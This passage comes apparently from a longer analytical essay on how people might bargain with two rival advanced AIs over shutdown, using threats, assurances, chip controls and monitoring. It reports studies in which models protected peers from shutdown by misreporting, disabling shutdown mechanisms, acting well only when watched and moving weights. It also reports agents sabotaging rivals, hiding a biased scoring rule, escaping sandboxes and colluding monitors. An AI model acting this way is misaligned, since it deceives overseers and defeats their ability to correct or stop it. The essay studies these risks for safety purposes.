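Neutrality is the natural choice for people who cannot tell which AI is more dangerous, or who think that the winner would turn on them. It preserves A's advantage, leaving A with its 60 per cent chance of winning and B with its 40. People also need to make their neutrality believable. If A thought there was a one-in-four chance that people would back B, its expected prize at r = 0.9 would be 46.5 instead of 60. A would therefore give up as much as 13.5 for a reliable assurance that people would stay out.

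People could also make their neutrality conditional by announcing that they will act only against the first AI to break a stated limit, such as copying itself to outside machines. At r = 0.9, a breach that people noticed would reduce the offender's expected prize from 60 to 6 if it were A, or from 40 to 4 if it were B. If people noticed only half of all breaches, the average loss per breach would be 27 for A and 18 for B. People wouldn't have to decide in advance which AI they prefer, and each AI would have a reason to report the other's breaches.

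Threatening to side with one AI against the other does little to deter a breach that A and B commit together. People could still punish one of them, but the pair would keep the whole prize between them and could compensate the punished AI if the other still planned to pursue its goals. To make both worse off, people would have to be ready to stop both.

### Stopping both

At r = 0.9, an attempt to stop both AIs reduces their combined share from 100 to 19. People don't have to trust either AI or work out which is worse, and if the attempt succeeds, neither AI is left to break its promises. Threatening to stop both is also the only threat that still works if A and B can make binding agreements with each other. Together they would lose nothing if people sided with one of them, but they would give up as much as 81 of their 100 to avoid an attempt to stop both.

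It would also give up as much as 81 to disable the switches. As long as people only take sides, A gains from a switch that works against B. A threat to stop both AIs gives them a common enemy, much like Salib and Goldstein's conflict between people and a single AI. People could reduce this danger by shutting down both AIs only for a breach they commit together, so that either AI could avoid a joint shutdown by refusing to take part.

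If humans try to shut down both AIs and only one attempt succeeds, they have in effect sided with the survivor, which gets the prize without having given anything up for it. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that exactly one AI survives is 18 per cent at r = 0.9 and 42 per cent at r = 0.3.

The same risk discourages the operators, who may be rivals themselves. If A's company stops A and B's company doesn't stop B, A's company loses the market to its competitor. The stakes are higher between countries. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint halt in December 2027 and agree on nothing. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

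The AI Futures Project now recommends a similar deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group is calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Slowing development is easier to accept than stopping two profitable AIs, but it leaves A and B running.

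Rival operators could shut down their AIs in stages. Each might switch off a tenth of its AI's chips, let the other side's inspectors check, and then switch off the next tenth. An operator that discovered cheating would be only one stage behind. *AI 2027* describes a similar treaty, in which both countries replace their chips gradually so that neither can gain by backing out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a paper on what the operators would need for this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training new models, on further training existing ones, and on running models. A and B already exist, so limits on training new models would have little effect on them. The operators would have to restrict where the two can run.

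Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of each measure, though they call the ratings preliminary. High means no technological obstacle remains, medium means the measure still needs significant work, and low means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | What it would do about A and B | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Show where either AI could run | High |
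| Inspecting data centres | Let each operator check on the other | High |
| Limiting or switching off chips at the data centre | Stop the copies that run there | High |
| Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Leave fewer places to inspect | Medium |
| Securing model weights | Prevent new copies elsewhere | Medium |
| Location and usage controls built into chips | Extend control beyond the inspected sites | Low |
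| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Stop copies on private machines | Low |

The measures that need no new technology depend on access to data centres, so the main obstacle to using them is political. The least developed measures matter most if a copy of an AI has left those data centres. Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly straightforward in an emergency to shut down AIs still confined to data centres, but they do not know whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they list for research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

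Some of the plans Barnett and colleagues compare need less cooperation. A moratorium on making advanced chips would be relatively easy to verify, because chip factories are few, large and expensive. A country might even impose one on its own as a last resort, and they suggest that this possibility could encourage rivals to coordinate. But a moratorium would leave A and B with the chips they already have.

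Another plan, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects. If Washington could disable a Chinese AI, B, through sabotage, it could offer an American AI, A, the removal of its rival without Beijing's consent. But sabotage may only slow B down. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent, and China makes vague threats of nuclear war.

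## Whether an AI would help people shut down another AI

If an operator agrees to shut B down in return for something from A, it needs little else from A except that A not interfere. Other offers depend on A's active help. A reward for exposing B works only if A will give evidence against it, and a company that uses A to monitor B's agents relies on A to raise the alarm. Any ordinary AI system with no stake in the contest could also spoil a shutdown if operators use it to manage servers or carry out orders.

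A has an obvious reason to help people shut down B. In the illustration with a prize of 100 and a switch that works 90 per cent of the time, human action against B is worth 36 to A. But in several experiments from 2026, AI models protected other models from shutdown even though nobody asked them to and they gained nothing by it. If A behaved the same way towards B, it might turn down an offer that looks to be in its interest.

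### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks in which doing the job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. The model under test had to evaluate the other model, its "peer", or look after files that included the peer's weights. It also received a record of their past work together, which showed a cooperative, mixed or uncooperative peer, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. The instructions never mentioned protecting the peer.

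All eight models protected their peers in some runs. They misreported a peer's performance, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved correctly only when they expected people to be watching, or moved the peer's weights out of reach. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which tested seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good record in 99.7 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent.

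Models protected uncooperative peers less than cooperative ones, but Kahn reports some protection of uncooperative peers in all seven models. This is the important result for people who hope to set A against B. An uncooperative peer is still very different from a rival, though. The model loses nothing if the peer keeps running, whereas B's survival lowers A's chance of reaching its goal.

Some models interfered in secret, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models and sorted their behaviour into strategic override, refusal on principle and full compliance. Operators can tolerate an open refusal because they know B is still running and can find another way to stop it. Secret interference is worse because they may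 believe B is off when it isn't.

Both studies also found that models protect themselves more when they know of a peer. Yang measured an increase in self-protection from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. This could be a problem for someone bargaining with A, because offering to shut down B reveals that B exists. If knowing about B makes A harder to shut down, the offer weakens any accompanying threat against A. Nobody knows whether learning of a rival would have the same effect as learning of a colleague.

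### How well the result holds up

A 2026 replication repeated the tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. In most tasks, models again protected peers more when the record was better, but the sizes of the effects were less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, their results also differed from the published ones, perhaps because Google had altered the model or the service around it.

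With only fifty runs, a measured rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the replication supports the direction of the effect much better than any particular percentage. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. An operator could not safely assume that a rate measured in one model applies to another, or even that it will still hold a month later.

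The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. Samples of this size could easily have missed a ten-point difference, but the result is evidence against a strong loyalty specific to AIs. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The human comparison favours the general aversion. That is mildly encouraging for people who want A's help, because reluctance to harm colleagues of any kind does not mean that A sides with B against them.

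### Interference without a task to finish

Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published a larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, on 23 September 2026. Financial Express reports that they tested 17 models and that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The agents had no assignment that a shutdown would interrupt; the researchers asked them only to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

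How to interpret the 30-point gap depends on the control runs, which neither outlet describes. If they contained the same shutdown mechanism but no other agent to protect, then models disable such a mechanism out of curiosity or by mistake roughly 8.4 per cent of the time, and the gap comes from the other agent's presence. If the control runs also differed in some other way, that difference could explain part of the gap.

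The rate depended heavily on the circumstances. The right-hand column of the table lists what each result would suggest for an operator who wants to stop B, if the result carried over.

| Circumstance | Interference | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown looks more final | Higher | Pause B and keep its weights |
| More agents take part | Higher | Involve few AI systems in the shutdown |
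| The other agent is unfamiliar | Lower | Use systems that have never worked with B |
| Agents have an unrelated task | Almost none | Keep bystander systems at their normal work |
| The task itself triggers the shutdown | Higher again | Have people or ordinary software carry it out |
| Shutdown looks routine | Much lower | Stop and restart systems regularly |
| Instructions forbid interference | Lower, but not zero | Do not rely on a ban alone |

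The first row adds a reason to prefer a renewable pause to deletion, even though deletion is worth slightly more to A.

None of the agents stood to gain from the shutdown, so they are more like an operator's everyday AI tools than like A. Suppose such a tool interfered with a shutdown 38 per cent of the time and always succeeded. A switch that would otherwise work in 90 per cent of cases would then work in only 56 per cent, and the value to either AI of having human backing, rather than its rival having it, would fall from 90 to 56. In this way, systems that take no part in the bargain can weaken it. The 38 per cent figure is a laboratory rate and not a forecast, and Financial Express cautions that the study does not show that today's systems would resist a shutdown in the real world.

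### Did the models misunderstand the test?

Sceptics answer that such results come from unclear instructions or from models role-playing in an obviously artificial story. The best evidence for the first explanation is Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which re-examined the maths test by Schlatter and colleagues. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test and counted how often the model accepted the shutdown immediately. Any other response counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to submit its answers early.

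| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| Same, but shutdown means the model is wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The model's written reasoning was consistent with this. When the model failed to comply after the advance instruction, the stated reason was the need to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the test is too sensitive to wording to provide good evidence of a survival drive, though the model might still have a mild preference for staying on. The company does not claim that its wording would work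 everywhere.

A commenter objected that the model had still reasoned that staying on would help it finish its task, and had just given more weight to an explicit order. The commenter argued that better wording would fix one such case at a time, while stronger models would find more of them. One of the investigators replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself. The dispute matters less for A and B, since clearer instructions would not remove their long-term goals.

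The same explanation fits the peer tests poorly. Models in Potter and colleagues' tests deliberately did their task badly to prevent a peer's shutdown, whereas those in the maths test resisted shutdown so they could keep working. Dawn Song, who led the peer research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. The replication also suggests that Kimi K2.5 seems to have chosen to misbehave rather than misunderstood its instructions. In 99 per cent of the runs in which it misbehaved, it noticed the conflict with its instructions and offered a justification, according to another model's classification, which may have included errors.

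Ambiguity could explain more of the results in the study by Knecht and colleagues. An agent that was told only to look around and then found a mechanism for shutting down another agent might reasonably take the mechanism to be the point of the exercise. This would explain why interference almost disappeared when the agent had an unrelated task, but it would not so easily explain why interference fell when the other agent was unfamiliar.

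Role-play is harder to rule out in either study. Potter and colleagues list it as a possible cause, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm produced by safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. They set their tests in a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is also the name of the leading company in *AI 2027*. A model trained on that story might recognise the setting and act out the plot. The researchers ran some tests in software that businesses use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved its peer's weights. But those tests used the same story, so only the software was more realistic.

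To a bargainer, it would matter why a model protects another AI. A model that is loyal in a story where the other AI is its colleague might be just as ready to compete ruthlessly in a story where the other AI is its rival. If safety training has made a model too reluctant to harm others, it might accept another AI being paused more easily than being deleted. Neither case would tell us much about an AI that protects others because doing so serves its own goal.

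Thorstad argues that shutdown tests in which some leading models resist may support the claim that some future models will also resist in some situations, but do not show that they would resist when the result would be a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a model inflating a colleague's grade today is only weak evidence about whether A would protect B when B's survival might prevent A from achieving any of its goals.

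### Rivals with something to gain

A test in which A has no stake may not show how strong its reluctance is. Suppose A is reluctant, for whatever reason, to help shut B down, and we measure that reluctance in the same units as the prize. If A gains nothing from the shutdown, a reluctance of 1 is enough to make it refuse, but if it gains 36, it refuses only when its reluctance is above 36. A protection rate of 99 per cent in a test without stakes is compatible with either level of reluctance, so such tests cannot show whether A would accept the offer.

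An Anthropic study from August 2026 came closer to real rivalry. Three agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions. According to Inc. Russia, the agents came to treat one another as deliberate obstacles and resorted to sabotage. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly settled these conflicts by force, while the more capable Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of cases. Some groups held a tournament after agreeing that the losers would give way, even if that meant departing from the user's instructions.

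This gives some support to Ruthenis's argument that capable AIs would settle with each other at people's expense. It also shows a weakness in such settlements. In several of the tournaments, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring rule that looked neutral but favoured the agent, and deliberately hid this. A rival that discovered the trick would have good reason to listen to a human offer. In Inc. Russia's account, however, nobody offered to remove one agent for the benefit of another, and the agents could lose only a software task.

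Nobody seems to have tested how an AI responds when it has a real conflict with another AI and people make it a believable offer to shut that AI down. An experiment could give one AI, A, a goal that another, B, obstructs, offer to pause B in return for something that sets A back, and let B make a counter-offer. Varying the value of the pause would show roughly how much A must gain to overcome its reluctance. The experimenters would also need to check whether A invents evidence against B. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests into records of real agent work, which could perhaps make such a test more realistic. It too found models that gave the priority of their task as a reason not to comply, so the instructions would have to be very clear.

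Testing each AI separately would not be enough. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) starts from a standard model in which an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them intervene. It shows that AIs that would each accept intervention on their own can resist it as a group once each accounts for the others' behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws a similar conclusion from real cases, including the agents that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

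### When the monitors are AIs too

If people need AIs to monitor other AIs, the effects of a reluctance to report can compound. Mohseni models this with a population of aligned and misaligned AI systems. Each aligned system leaves people a share x_a of the resources it could use and keeps 1 − x_a. Misaligned systems leave people nothing, but monitors detect each one with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Mohseni assumes that each type spreads in proportion to what it keeps, so misaligned systems become a larger share of the population whenever σq is less than x_a.

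Now suppose that the monitors come from the same population and that misaligned monitors never report anyone. If q₀ is the detection rate with only aligned monitors and z is the misaligned share of the population, the detection rate falls to q₀(1 − z). The two types spread equally fast when σq₀(1 − z) = x_a, which gives the tipping point

z† = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

With x_a = 0.2, σ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.5, the tipping point is reached when 50 per cent of the systems are misaligned. If 40 per cent are misaligned, the average penalty is 0.24, more than the 0.2 that aligned systems give up, and the misaligned systems die out. At 60 per cent, the penalty is only 0.16, and they take over. Better detection raises the tipping point gradually. It would be about 69 per cent if q₀ were 0.8, and about 17 per cent if q₀ were 0.3.

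Mohseni treats the misaligned systems as if they all covered for one another, but rivals might not. Suppose that 40 per cent of the systems are aligned, 30 per cent belong to A's faction and 30 per cent to B's. If the two factions cover for each other, the average penalty is 0.16 and both grow. If each protects only its own members and reports the other as reliably as an aligned monitor would, the penalty rises to 0.28 and both shrink. The penalty reaches the break-even level of 0.2 if each faction reports the other a third as often as an aligned monitor would. So AIs that report their rivals only some of the time could still be useful monitors.

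This advantage disappears if one faction becomes too large. A faction with 55 per cent of the systems would face an average penalty of only 0.18 and keep growing, even if every other monitor reported it. The extended example also leaves out false reports. If A's systems accused aligned systems as well as B's, the penalties would hold back the systems that people want to keep.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. A model from another developer may not count as an outsider, since it could share the same reluctance to harm a fellow agent. Human inspectors and simple software that counts running copies or measures power use would do better, although they would notice less of what B is planning. They are well suited to confirming that B is off, so the operator doesn't have to rely on A's report.

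## Whether threats and promises about these powers can be believed

B, the threatened AI, decides whether to comply before anyone acts, so its decision depends on what it expects people to do. A count of running copies can show that B is off, but only after the bargaining is over. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will prevent the punishment. An intruder ordered to halt at gunpoint has a reason to halt only if he thinks the guard will then hold fire. Likewise, a threat to shut B down unless it complies fails if B expects to be shut down either way.

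Some arithmetic shows how much each half matters. In the running example, deletion would cost B 19 percentage points of its chance of success. Suppose that complying, perhaps by handing over the security holes it has found, would cost B another 5 points whether or not it survived. B then does better to comply only if

(chance of deletion after refusing − chance of deletion after complying) × 19 > 5,

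so the two chances must differ by more than about 26 percentage points.

| Chance of deletion if B refuses | Chance of deletion if B complies | What B gains by complying | What complying costs B | Does B comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 3.8 points | 5 points | No |
| 50% | 10% | 7.6 points | 5 points | Yes |
| 30% | 0% | 5.7 points | 5 points | Yes |

A weak threat with a firm assurance works here, while a strong threat with a poor assurance does not.

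To punish a refusal, B's company has to notice it and act on it. If it notices 40 per cent of refusals and acts on half of those, the chance of deletion after refusing is only 20 per cent, which is too low to deter refusal even if complying carried no risk of deletion. The chance of deletion after complying can also be higher than the company intends. A monitor may raise a false alarm, another operator may act on its own, or the company may retire B on schedule.

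Having a rival, A, makes AI system B's position worse, because A would give something in exchange for B's deletion. B has to consider that people might accept its cooperation now and A's offer later. If people keep offering A the removal of B, they cannot also convince B that good conduct will save it, unless they limit the offer in advance, for instance to cases where B has broken a stated rule. A also has a reason to discredit any assurance that people give B, because B is more likely to break the rules and be shut down if it sees no benefit in complying.

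Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says an AI deciding whether to go rogue compares its best "rogue" option with its best option within the rules. A reliable off switch makes the rogue option worse, and a believable assurance makes staying within the rules better. An operator who shuts down AIs that have behaved well makes staying within the rules less attractive, which cancels the benefit of the switch. Carlsmith also notes that an AI might take all its harmful actions in one short burst, before its overseers can respond. The threat of later punishment does little to deter a breach that would put the AI beyond punishment.

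### What it costs to carry out a threat

B will believe a threat if it expects its company to lose less by acting than by backing down. Lost revenue is the easiest of these losses to estimate. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The figure is uncertain and covers the whole company, so stopping one model should cost less. Suppose B earns its company $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example about fines. A day without B would then cost the company up to $27 million, or about $9 million if two thirds of that business moved to its older models.

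Anthropic had a fallback of this sort when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, but sessions already open on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests to it through the developer platform stopped working.

Even a very short stop could be expensive, because some customers might never come back. If customers who account for 5 per cent of B's revenue moved to a competitor, the company would lose $500 million a year, about as much as it would lose from a 55-day shutdown at $9 million a day in lost sales.

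Shutting down a model would also hurt its customers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt business processes overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. B's company might not have to pay for this damage, but its customers would complain to it and to their governments. An AI could try to make itself harder to shut down by being useful to as many hospitals, banks and small businesses as possible.

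Customers' own threats also look weak, because many organisations seem to lack a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, a software company, had forecast that 60 per cent would lack one, but its survey of 459 security and compliance professionals put the figure at 79 per cent, ITPro reports. Barlet advises businesses to arrange alternative models and avoid needless dependence on one provider. His aim is to keep businesses running, but these steps would also make a threat to shut B down more believable.

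The other half of the comparison is the harm from backing down, which is harder to quantify. It includes whatever harm B goes on to do and the lost credibility of later threats. If B's company lets one breach pass, B has less reason to expect a response to the next, and so does any later model that learns about the episode from its training data.

An operator whose threat would be expensive to carry out can start with a cheaper one. If revenue fell in proportion to compute, cutting B's compute by a tenth would cost B's company about $3 million a day. The smaller cut would also harm B less, but B might find the threat much easier to believe. An 80 per cent chance of losing 2 points gives B more reason to comply than a 5 per cent chance of losing 19, because the average loss is 1.6 points rather than 0.95.

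A threat to stop an AI is also easier to believe if stopping is the default, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts. Nobody has to volunteer to accept the losses from a stop, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to argue against it. A law can also help by making it expensive to back down. The fines in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, up to $20 million a day, would make obeying the cheaper choice if a shutdown cost B's company $9 million a day, but not if it cost $27 million.

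### What the companies stopped in 2026

Developers stopped a good deal of work in 2026, and B could use their record to judge how far its own company might go.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Was a product withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government order | Fable 5 for 19 days; Mythos 5 for about two weeks for some US organisations and longer for others | Yes |
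| July and August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | None reported |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | None reported |
| September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | None reported |
| Autumn | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | It was not yet on sale |

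OpenAI's first pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, when it says it immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for some work, including runs that could execute code. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's August announcement of a two-week training pause, which gave it time to test its defences and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments and halted external cyber evaluations.

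These pauses set OpenAI back. The company writes that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some evidence that a developer will accept large losses when its own systems alarm it, even while competitors keep working. But OpenAI also felt pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments outside the company.

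In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

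OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, an outsider relying on OpenAI's announcements could not have told whether the pause was still in force. If people had promised A that another company's training would stay paused, A would have needed some other way to check.

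The Straits Times also reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An AI that knew of such a gap in monitoring could expect to get away with a breach even if it was sure the company would punish any it found.

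This record gives only limited support to a threat against B. The pauses mostly stopped training and internal use, so they delayed new models while existing products stayed on sale. B might not mind a pause in training if it expected the training to produce its replacement. OpenAI resumed when it had repaired its own systems, and it did not offer to lift a pause in return for something from a model. The closest precedent for B is the government-ordered withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the only products in the table that customers lost.

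Even this precedent is weaker than it looks. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and am.ee reports that subscribers were to have it at no extra charge until 22 June, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic complied, but Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company did not accept a possible narrow jailbreak as a reason to recall a commercial model, and feared that the same standard could stop every new release in the industry.

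Anthropic also restored the model unchanged. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the company added a classifier, a separate AI system that detects requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to Opus 4.8. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, the government's AI testing centre endorsed the fix, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If B judged by this case, it would expect a delay of about three weeks and a new filter, but no change to its goals.

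Company policy gives mixed evidence about whether such threats are credible. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public rules for how it develops more dangerous models, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. If the companies behind A and B had a similar condition and were close competitors, neither would have a significant lead, so the rivalry that makes a shutdown valuable to the other AI would also make each company less willing to carry one out.

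OpenAI has proposed something closer to stopping by default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that new requirements of this kind were already slowing its releases. There is therefore more reason to expect developers to stop a model still in training than one that is already earning money.

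### Why an AI might not believe an assurance

An assurance is harder to demonstrate than a threat. An operator can prove that it is able and willing to cut B's compute by doing so for an hour, but leaving B alone for an hour doesn't prove that it will leave B alone next year.

B also has to work out whether the offer is real. Its operator chooses most of what it sees, can train it on invented documents and can erase its memory of a conversation. The offer could be real, it could be a staged test, or almost everything B knows could be false. B can set aside the last possibility because no choice would reliably help it in that case. To decide between the other two, it can consider how hard the evidence would be to fake.

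How easily B's company can deceive it depends on the conditions B works under. If B only answers short text messages that its company filters, the company can easily fake an email. If B has spent months on real research, with long-term memory and internet access, a consistent fake would be much harder to produce. The same freedom makes B harder to supervise. People may therefore find it easiest to reassure the AIs with the most room to cause trouble, and they should not loosen their controls just to make an offer more convincing.

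Negotiating is itself risky for B. Redwood Research notes that people may learn private information from the AI, while the AI by default forgets the talks. An operator could hold the same conversation with a hundred copies of B, note what each reveals and then make the lowest offer that most copies accepted. The operator could also retrain B as soon as B admits to having other goals. The operator would have to promise not to use what it learns, and B would have to believe that promise too.

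One way to keep a model's questions about an offer from revealing that it is misaligned is to tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were. A model would then have to disclose its real goals only if it accepted. Another is to let representatives of both sides talk in an isolated system that releases the agreed terms and then erases everything else. Both ideas need more work. Even a failed negotiation can reveal information, because an AI that refuses a generous offer probably thinks it has a good alternative.

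An assurance to A about B raises a different problem, because A has to know whether B is really off. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers everywhere could see that it no longer answered. A could check such a shutdown from many sources, as long as its own company did not control all of them. But A could not see whether B's company was still running copies internally. Deletion would be even harder to prove, since someone might have kept a backup. A might therefore concede less for a deletion it cannot verify than for a visible pause that people renew every month.

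Even if A believes the offer is real, the company may not keep it. The people who made it may leave, a new owner may take over, or directors may decide that the company cannot afford it. Anthropic's policy change in February shows that a company can revise even a published commitment. A company also cannot bind a government that has, or claims, the authority to intervene. If Anthropic had promised Fable 5 on 9 June to keep it in service for a year, the company would have broken that promise on 12 June, whatever its intentions.

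Outsiders have the reverse difficulty, because A's company controls the system that has to receive their offer. A foundation or a government might offer A generous terms, but the company could block the message, train A to refuse all offers, or train it on so many false ones that it ignores the real one. A deal over B's removal therefore probably needs A's company to take part, or at least not to interfere.

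The chance that A receives a promised reward is the chance that the offer is real multiplied by the chance that people would honour a real offer. Suppose A would lose 3 points by helping people, and they promise it a reward worth 5. A should accept only if it thinks it is more than 60 per cent likely to receive the reward. If it puts the two chances at 70 and 80 per cent, the combined chance is 56 per cent and A refuses. A reward worth 6 would lower the threshold to 50 per cent and A would accept. Redwood Research suggests raising the reward in this way to make up for doubt, but warns that an implausibly large offer may itself reduce trust.

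Each copy of the AI also has to know the terms. If one copy of B makes an agreement, other copies may carry on as before. Redwood Research proposes either having the AI write a summary of the deal that goes at the start of later tasks, or training the model on documents about the deal. It thinks training is probably best in practice. But developers use the same kind of training to plant false beliefs in models for experiments, so a model that knows this has a reason to doubt even true documents. Each copy also has to know about threats, since it can't take a penalty into account if it has never heard of it.

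### Could a rival copy the offer?

In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player cannot have a guaranteed advantage because the other could copy whatever produces it. The same reasoning can count against deals with AIs. If people can win A's help with some offer, B could make the same offer and win A's help against people. Applied to A and B, the argument needs four premises:

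1. B can supply what A wants from people.
2. B can promise it at least as believably.
3. B can afford to give as much.
4. B can reach A before A accepts the human offer.

The first premise holds only for some offers. B might be able to give A money, computing time or a share of future influence. B can also promise to stop competing, which would give A much of what it would gain from B's removal. But B cannot stop A's company from deleting A, or make the company keep A's weights. People do best to offer protections like these, which depend on their control of the machines A runs on.

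The second premise matters much more. Neither people nor B can easily prove that they will keep a promise once they have what they wanted. But people have courts, written contracts, long-lived institutions and thousands of years of records of kept and broken promises. A can know these records well from its training. B may have no history of keeping agreements with anyone. If very capable AIs could inspect each other's goals, as Ruthenis suggests, B would gain an advantage that people could not match. Until then, work to make human promises more credible could decide which offer A prefers.

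As for the third premise, B may be able to deliver what it promises only after it has won. In the earlier example, A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and B has a 40 per cent chance of winning if people stay neutral. Suppose B promises A 30 out of the 100, but A thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that B would keep its promise if it won. The promise is then worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 30, or 3, to A. People could beat this by offering computing time worth 4. If A is 95 per cent sure of getting it, their offer is worth 3.8. To match that, B would have to raise A's confidence to about 32 per cent or promise a larger share.

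The fourth premise is stronger here than in Redwood Research's case of an early AI, because that AI's future rival cannot yet bargain. However, people may control how A and B communicate, which would weaken the premise. On balance, the argument looks convincing against large promises about the distant future, because B can offer the same thing and people's promises are least credible there. It is much weaker against small payments that people make immediately.

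A deal with A is most useful when people cannot get the help they want through training. If they can check the help, they may not need a deal, because they could reward A in training for the behaviour they want. This works for ordinary tasks that A can repeat thousands of times, but people often need something from A only once, such as the location of a security hole. A could also avoid showing a behaviour during training, which would leave nothing to reward. And some work, such as difficult safety research, may take years to judge.

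### Ways to make a promise easier to believe

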